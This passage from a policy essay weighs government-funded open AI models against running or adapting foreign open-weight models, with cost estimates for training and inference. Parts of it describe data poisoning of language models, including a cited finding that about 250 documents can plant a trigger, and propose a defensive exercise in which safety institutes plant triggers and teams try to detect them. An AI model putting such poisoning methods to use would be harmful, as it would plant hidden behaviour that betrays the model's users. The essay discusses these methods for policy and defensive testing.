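A publicly funded, fully open model would deal with several of these problems. Reviewers could search the training data for planted text, and the exercise with four teams suggests this helps a great deal. The funder would know who trained the model and could hold them responsible. Before paying, the funder could also require tests for hijacking, secure code and fairness in its own languages.

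Outsiders could still plant behaviour in such a model by putting text online for it to learn from. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple trigger that made a model produce gibberish. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Reviewers would have to look for a few hundred documents among billions. Publishing the training data also shows attackers which websites to target next time.

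A training record could also be false. Fully checking it would require repeating the training and comparing the results, which would cost about as much as the original training. A consortium could instead place inspectors from several countries in the data centre during training, or have them rerun randomly chosen parts of it.

A fully open model would be no harder to hijack than any other open-weight model of the same quality. It would probably also reflect the views of whoever paid for it. A Polish ministry might have good political reasons to trust a European model more than a Chinese one, but the ministry would still have to review the code the model wrote for a substation.

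### Tests that would answer the question

The claim about verification is the easiest to test. A group of safety institutes could take copies of several open-weight models and plant triggers in some of them. Independent teams would try to identify the altered copies. Some teams would get only customer access, some the weights, and some both the weights and the data used to plant the trigger. If teams with weights alone found most of the triggers with few false alarms, Brookings's case for open models would be much stronger, and a bar on Chinese ones would be hard to defend. If only the teams with the data succeeded, governments would have a good security reason to fund fully open models.

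CAISI could separate the effects of a model's nationality from those of its openness by running its hijacking tests on American open-weight models, such as Ergo and Beam, alongside the newest Chinese ones. Someone should also repeat CrowdStrike's coding test on all these models, using politically sensitive names from several countries.

One well-documented case of a trigger planted in a Chinese model would quickly change the debate. Other governments run the same weights, so if the committees' classified annex describes such a trigger, the US government should publish enough detail for them to find it in their own copies.

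## What public money has bought, and what a public model would cost

A public funder can insist on getting a model's training data and a full record of its training, but it first has to pay for a model that people will use. Governments outside the United States and China have tried to fund such models since 2023. Their programmes have produced useful small and medium-sized models for tens of millions of dollars each, but nothing close to the frontier. A ministry could instead download a large open-weight model and run it for roughly $4 million to $5 million a year.

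### The main programmes

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) tracks government-backed AI projects outside the two producer states in its Sovereign AI Index. The index listed 184 projects by June 2026, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Data centres and other infrastructure made up 59 percent of them, and models 32 percent. The table covers seven of the model programmes.

| Programme | Public money | How the developers built the model | What they publish |
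|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | About CHF 20 million for the wider research initiative, plus time on a public supercomputer | From scratch, up to 70 billion parameters | Weights, code, data recipe and training record |
| SOOFI (Germany) | About €20 million | From scratch, with a target of about 100 billion parameters | Weights |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €20.6 million from the EU, in a total budget of €37.4 million | From scratch, in several sizes | Weights, code and, where the law allows, data |
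| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | €13.5 million | From scratch | Access under licence, with fees for professional users |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | S$70 million for the national language-model programme | Early versions from scratch, later ones on Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Weights |
| Ai2's open models (United States) | $75 million from the National Science Foundation, plus $77 million from Nvidia | From scratch; Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters | Weights, code, data and training record |
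| A.X K1 (South Korea) | Undisclosed | From scratch, 519 billion parameters | Weights |

The disclosed public grants add up to a little over $200 million. Britain plans to spend about five times as much, £750 million, on a supercomputer in Edinburgh due to open by 2030, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). Governments generally prefer to buy hardware. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that hardware accounted for 80 percent of the projects they launched in the first half of 2026.

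The models do fairly well for their size. The Apertus technical report ranks the model among the best fully open ones on multilingual tests. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) reports that Olmo 3 came close to a Qwen model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. South Korea's SK Telecom says that A.X K1 competes with leading open models and beats them in Korean. These are all the developers' own results. The models' main limitation is their size. About two-thirds of the models that governments have had trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and CNAS judges all of them to be far behind the frontier.

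GPT-NL differs from the others in how its developers handle training text. They use only material they have a right to use, and planned to share licence fees with the Dutch publishers that supplied some of it. This is fair to the publishers, but a model that users must pay for is no longer a public good in the economist's sense, and a small waterworks might well choose a free Chinese model instead.

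Even "from scratch" can be hard to define. South Korea's programme is a competition in which the government eliminates teams at each stage. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that part of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

### Starting from somebody else's weights

The Singaporean developers of SEA-LION trained their first models from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign ones. The later models performed better in Thai, Indonesian and other regional languages because the developers could spend their money on local text instead of on basic training in grammar, arithmetic and programming.

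In December 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar skipped the first stage by choosing Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for a national model. Gemma already handled Ukrainian reasonably well, and earlier Ukrainian-language models had used it. The partners planned to start training on Google's cloud and move the finished model to machines in Ukraine. The choice was sensible because a country at war could not wait years for a weaker model of its own.

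*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, used an index with data up to January 2026 to count 17 government-backed models trained from scratch, 19 built on other developers' weights and four that combined the two. The newsletter's author helped compile the index. Of the 50 model projects in the index at that time, 43 had published their weights or promised to.

A government that adapts an open model depends on someone else to release the next version. Meta's Llama is the most common base for adaptation, but Meta has said that its newer Muse Spark model is unsuitable for open release in its current form, and consensusdrift sees signs that Alibaba may also become less open. If nobody publishes a good successor, a ministry that has adapted Llama will have to find a new base or train its own model.

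### Who uses the results

The best example of a public model in government work comes from Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton of Switzerland. Officials there fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Translation does not need the newest model, and the canton has a good reason to run its own because the documents are confidential.

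But Llama Scout dates from April 2025. To learn whether Switzerland needed to train Apertus, the canton would have to fine-tune a current Qwen or Gemma on the same documents and compare the translations. It could also run either model privately.

There is little public evidence that armed forces or infrastructure operators depend on any of the models in the table. The Dutch forensic institute is a partner in GPT-NL, which brings that model close to police work. Governments elsewhere have begun to fund projects for particular sectors, and the index includes a French defence programme, a Ukrainian platform for defence data, a Korean model for shipbuilding and a Taiwanese one for finance. France's armed forces ministry is also buying from a private developer, Mistral, under an agreement to use its models on infrastructure under French control.

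Britain has started to pay for the software and machines that AI models run on. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), published on 2 December, announced two contracts. Arondite, a defence software company, will get £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Arondite's platform. Doubleword will get £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British machines for 18 months. A separate scheme is building open-source tools that work offline for defence and national security teams, according to the law firm CMS.

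Plans for a British model are less definite. George Williamson, who became head of the Alan Turing Institute this year, told the Guardian that the institute could not match the large laboratories' budgets but could build smaller, nationally owned models for startups. According to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026), he wants Britain to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. National ownership would achieve that whether or not the institute published the weights.

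A private company may build a sovereign UK model first. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's plan to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Cosine's partners include BT, HSBC and the arms manufacturer BAE, so it already has likely customers in telecoms, banking and defence. Most of the public programmes began building models before they had likely customers.

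### What remains American

About three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of these attempts at independence include an American supplier. Nvidia provides the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Llama.

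CNAS concludes that a national data centre "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". It is right that the dependence remains, but it overlooks how quickly each kind can do harm. Access to a rented model can end the same day. If Washington stopped sales of Nvidia chips, those already in a Danish data centre would keep working, much as stored weights would, and Denmark would have trouble only when it next needed spare parts or more capacity, perhaps years later.

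Although the index covers 67 countries, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, some of which they have only announced. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

### The price of a training run

Researchers estimate the computation needed for a training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters used for each token, then by the number of tokens in the training text. For Apertus this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 4.4 million chip-hours.

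In practice, training takes longer because machines fail and chips wait for one another. The Apertus team estimated that its largest model would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which is twice what the rule predicts.

The next table shows the cost of three runs at $3 per chip-hour, a round figure for renting this kind of chip. The figures for A.X K1 come from the index, and the figures for the other two come from their developers.

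| Model | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,024 for 56 days | 1.4 million | $4 million |
| A.X K1, 519 billion | 1,024 to 1,536 for 73 days | 1.8–2.7 million | $5–8 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 4,096 for 90 days | 8.8 million | $27 million |

A.X K1 has seven times as many parameters as Apertus but cost far less to train, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its network is divided into parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses only 33 billion parameters for each token. Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. According to Moonshot's model card, it uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

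If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a guess based on other large models, the rule gives 13 million chip-hours and a cost of about $40 million. Doubling the cost for delays, as with Apertus, gives about $80 million.

None of these sums includes salaries, data, failed runs or the experiments developers run to decide what to try. Those can cost much more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. A public laboratory can avoid some of these costs, but not all, by copying published methods.

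Training a frontier model costs far more. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that growth has continued, a frontier run would cost about $1.7 billion today. Other plausible growth rates give $1.3 billion to $2.8 billion, so $2 billion is a fair working figure.

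### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Matching last year's best model costs less than developing it did. Epoch found that better chips raise the computing available per dollar by about 30 percent a year. Training methods improve even faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a fixed level of ability by a factor of about 3.7 each year. Developers can save more by training on the outputs of older models.

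Frontier developers benefit from the same savings, but they put that money, and more, into building better models. Customers pay a premium for the best model, so no leading company wants to stop at last year's level.

These two rates give a rough cost for a model that trails the frontier. A frontier run costs 2.4 times as much today as it did a year ago, and the ability that last year's run produced has since become 3.7 times cheaper to reach. Matching last year's frontier therefore costs about a ninth of a current frontier run. Each further year behind the frontier divides the cost by about nine again.

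| Distance behind the frontier | Cost of one run, if a frontier run costs $2 billion |
|---|---|
| 6 months | $670 million |
| 1 year | $220 million |
| 18 months | $75 million |
| 2 years | $25 million |

The cost of staying a given distance behind the frontier grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, because the frontier keeps moving. A programme with a fixed budget therefore falls about another five months behind every year, even though each of its models is better than the last. A state that trained one new model a year for four years would pay about $5 billion for the final training runs alone if it stayed one year behind, and nearly $600 million if it stayed two years behind.

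The table probably overstates the cost of staying close behind the best closed models. K3's final training run cost perhaps $80 million or less by the estimate above, yet K3 trails those models by months rather than years on many tests. If the American accusations of distillation are right, Moonshot got part of that ability cheaply from its competitors by training K3 on their models' outputs. A European public laboratory could hardly do the same with Anthropic's models, and it should expect to pay more than Moonshot did.

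### A budget for running Kimi K3

A ministry that downloads K3 pays nothing for its training. Moonshot prepared K3 to work with weights stored in about four bits each, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. The shared scaling factors that the format needs add about 6 percent.

All of the weights have to be in fast memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of this memory, and Moonshot's model card on Dell's page lists that server as compatible. One server can hold K3 with room for the text of current conversations. i-SCOOP reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips so that the model can serve many people at a reasonable speed.

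The budget below is for 64 chips in eight servers. It assumes $600,000 for each server, somewhat more than the roughly $500,000 that comparable machines cost in 2025. Each server draws about 14 kilowatts, and cooling adds 30 percent to that. Electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an employee costs $200,000 a year in total.

| Item | Working | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 8 × $600,000 = $4.8 million, used for four years | $1.2 million |
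| Network, storage and spares | $1.2 million, used for four years | $0.3 million |
| Electricity | 146 kilowatts, day and night | $0.3 million |
| Space, repairs and support | A tenth of the purchase price | $0.6 million |
| Staff | Ten people | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $4.4 million |

Staff are the largest cost. Keeping one person on duty day and night, through holidays and illness, takes about five of the ten employees. The other five would test the model, adapt it and secure the machines. Over four years the whole arrangement would cost about $18 million, which is less than one Apertus training run and about 1/300 of the cost of trying to stay a year behind the frontier by training a new model every year.

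The hardware could cost more than this. The index gives a budget of €25 million for Adastra2, a French public machine with 112 AMD chips, though that may cover more than equipment. At the same price per chip, K3's cluster would cost $15 million and the annual total would rise to between $7 million and $8 million. A second site, in case of fire or attack, would add about $2.4 million a year to the original budget.

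Doubleword's British contract is worth about $1.8 million a year, less than the budget above but of a similar order. The Cabinet Office says Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the company already runs models on Isambard-AI for 90 to 95 percent less than other leading providers charge. Bristol hosts the machine, so it has reason to praise it, and the saving is overstated if the figure leaves out what taxpayers paid for the supercomputer.

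At Mythos Preview's price of $3,750 for a large code review, owning the cluster would be cheaper than using Mythos above about 1,170 reviews a year, or three a day. A ministry with less work than that would be paying extra for insurance, and might prefer to buy one server to practise on and share a larger cluster with its neighbours. The comparison also favours K3 because it doesn't account for K3 missing some flaws that Mythos would find.

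The hardware may not have enough memory for the next model. Moonshot went from one trillion parameters in Kimi K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3 in about a year, and K3.1 Pro is larger. A ministry that wants each new release will need more memory well before its four years are up, but one that stays with K3 can keep its machines. Its lawyers will also only have to review the licence once, which matters because Moonshot wrote its own licence instead of using a standard one.

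### Train, adapt, run or test

Governments can spend on four things, and the prices differ so much that a small state can usually afford all of them except training.

| Choice | Rough cost | What the state gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | $25 million for a run two years behind the frontier, $220 million for one year behind | Knowledge of the data, a skilled team, control over languages and size | Frontier ability, unless it spends billions |
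| Adapt | Under $1 million of computing, plus staff and data | A model that suits its language and tasks | A guaranteed base for the next version |
| Run | $4–8 million a year | A model that no supplier can withdraw | A say in what comes next |
| Test | A few million dollars a year for a share in a joint institute | Knowledge of which models are good and safe enough | A model |

Adaptation is cheap because it uses little text compared with what the base model was trained on. Training K3 on another 200 billion tokens, a large amount of text for Ukrainian or Danish, would take about 87,000 chip-hours by the same rule and cost $260,000. Even if the computing cost three times as much, collecting the text and paying the engineers would probably cost more.

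Testing benefits from scale because one institute's results are useful to every operator in the country and to its allies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises Britain's AISI another £120 million. But an institute needs the consent of developers, and possibly of their government, to test closed models. IPPR's *Locked in*, a November report from a British think tank, says that the United States has asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI. Nobody can withhold weights that are already public, so a state that relies on testing also benefits when developers publish them.

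Suppose a country has $20 million a year. If it spends everything on training, it gets one final run, which produces a model about two years behind the frontier, and has nothing left for the staff to run the model. It could instead run K3 at two sites for $6.8 million, adapt it for $2 million and pay $1 million into a joint testing institute. That would leave about $10 million for ordinary security and for renting the best closed model for difficult work. K3 would be a much better fallback than any model the country could have trained.

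Training a model from scratch still makes sense in some cases. A language community that commercial developers neglect may have no good base model to adapt. Some military systems may be so sensitive that reviewers need to be able to search the model's training data for planted behaviour. And if American and Chinese developers stopped publishing strong weights, states with a skilled team could respond sooner than those without one. A modest programme such as Apertus or Olmo maintains that skill, which may be worth more than the models it produces.

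More ambitious projects need partners, and IPPR advises Britain to pool capability with other middle powers to manage its dependence on American models. Even split among ten countries, staying a year behind the frontier would cost each about $500 million over four years. They would probably do better to agree in advance on what would trigger the spending, such as a year in which nobody publishes a good open model, and keep the money until then.

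### Whether basic security should come first

Woodward and Rogoyski object that a pound buys more protection when spent on patches and passwords than on training a model. Their objection is very strong against the expensive options. The $4.4 million for one K3 cluster would pay for 22 security engineers, or one for every six of the 130 South Korean financial firms that the regulator found deficient in basic security. The $220 million for a single training run to produce a model a year behind the frontier would pay for eight engineers at each of the 130 firms for a year.

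The objection is weaker against running a stored model, because patches and fallbacks protect against different events. A power company that has patched its systems but moved its security work to a rented model is still in trouble if the model disappears. But a waterworks that uses no AI for anything important doesn't need a fallback, and should spend the money on replacing its old equipment.

Hiring more engineers also brings diminishing returns. The first engineer at a neglected utility will find dozens of obvious weaknesses, while the tenth has to look for subtle flaws and may need a good model to find them. A country should therefore fund basic security until its worst-defended operators meet a decent standard, and buy a fallback when its ministries start to depend on rented models, as many already do.

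Britain's recent spending roughly fits this order. The October package gives £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, £60 million to a National Cyber Shield, and £2 million to Doubleword to run open-weight models. But the two larger items both involve AI tools for finding flaws or improving defences, and small operators also need people to fix what the tools find.

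### Records worth keeping

Governments could answer most of these questions from their own accounts. Each programme could publish its full cost, including salaries, failed training runs and donated supercomputer time. It could also publish the number of people who still use the model six months after release. A cost per regular user would make Apertus, SEA-LION and Olmo much easier to compare than their test scores do.

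The most useful experiment would be for Ticino to fine-tune Apertus, Gemma and a current Qwen model on the same translated documents, then have its translators grade the results without knowing which model produced them. This would cost a few thousand dollars. If Apertus won, that would be good evidence for training a model domestically. If it clearly lost, the reason to train one would be to know what is in the training data rather than to get better translations, and defence ministries could decide whether that was worth $25 million.

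Doubleword's contract should end in mid-2028. By then the British government will know what it costs to serve an open-weight model to its departments, how often the service failed and how many officials chose it over a rented model. If few did, a larger cluster would be hard to justify except as a reserve.

To compare AI tools with basic security, a regulator could offer one group of small utilities an engineer to patch and monitor their systems, and offer another group AI tools and shared staff to run them, at the same cost. A year later, authorised testers would attack the systems of both groups and of a third group that had received nothing.
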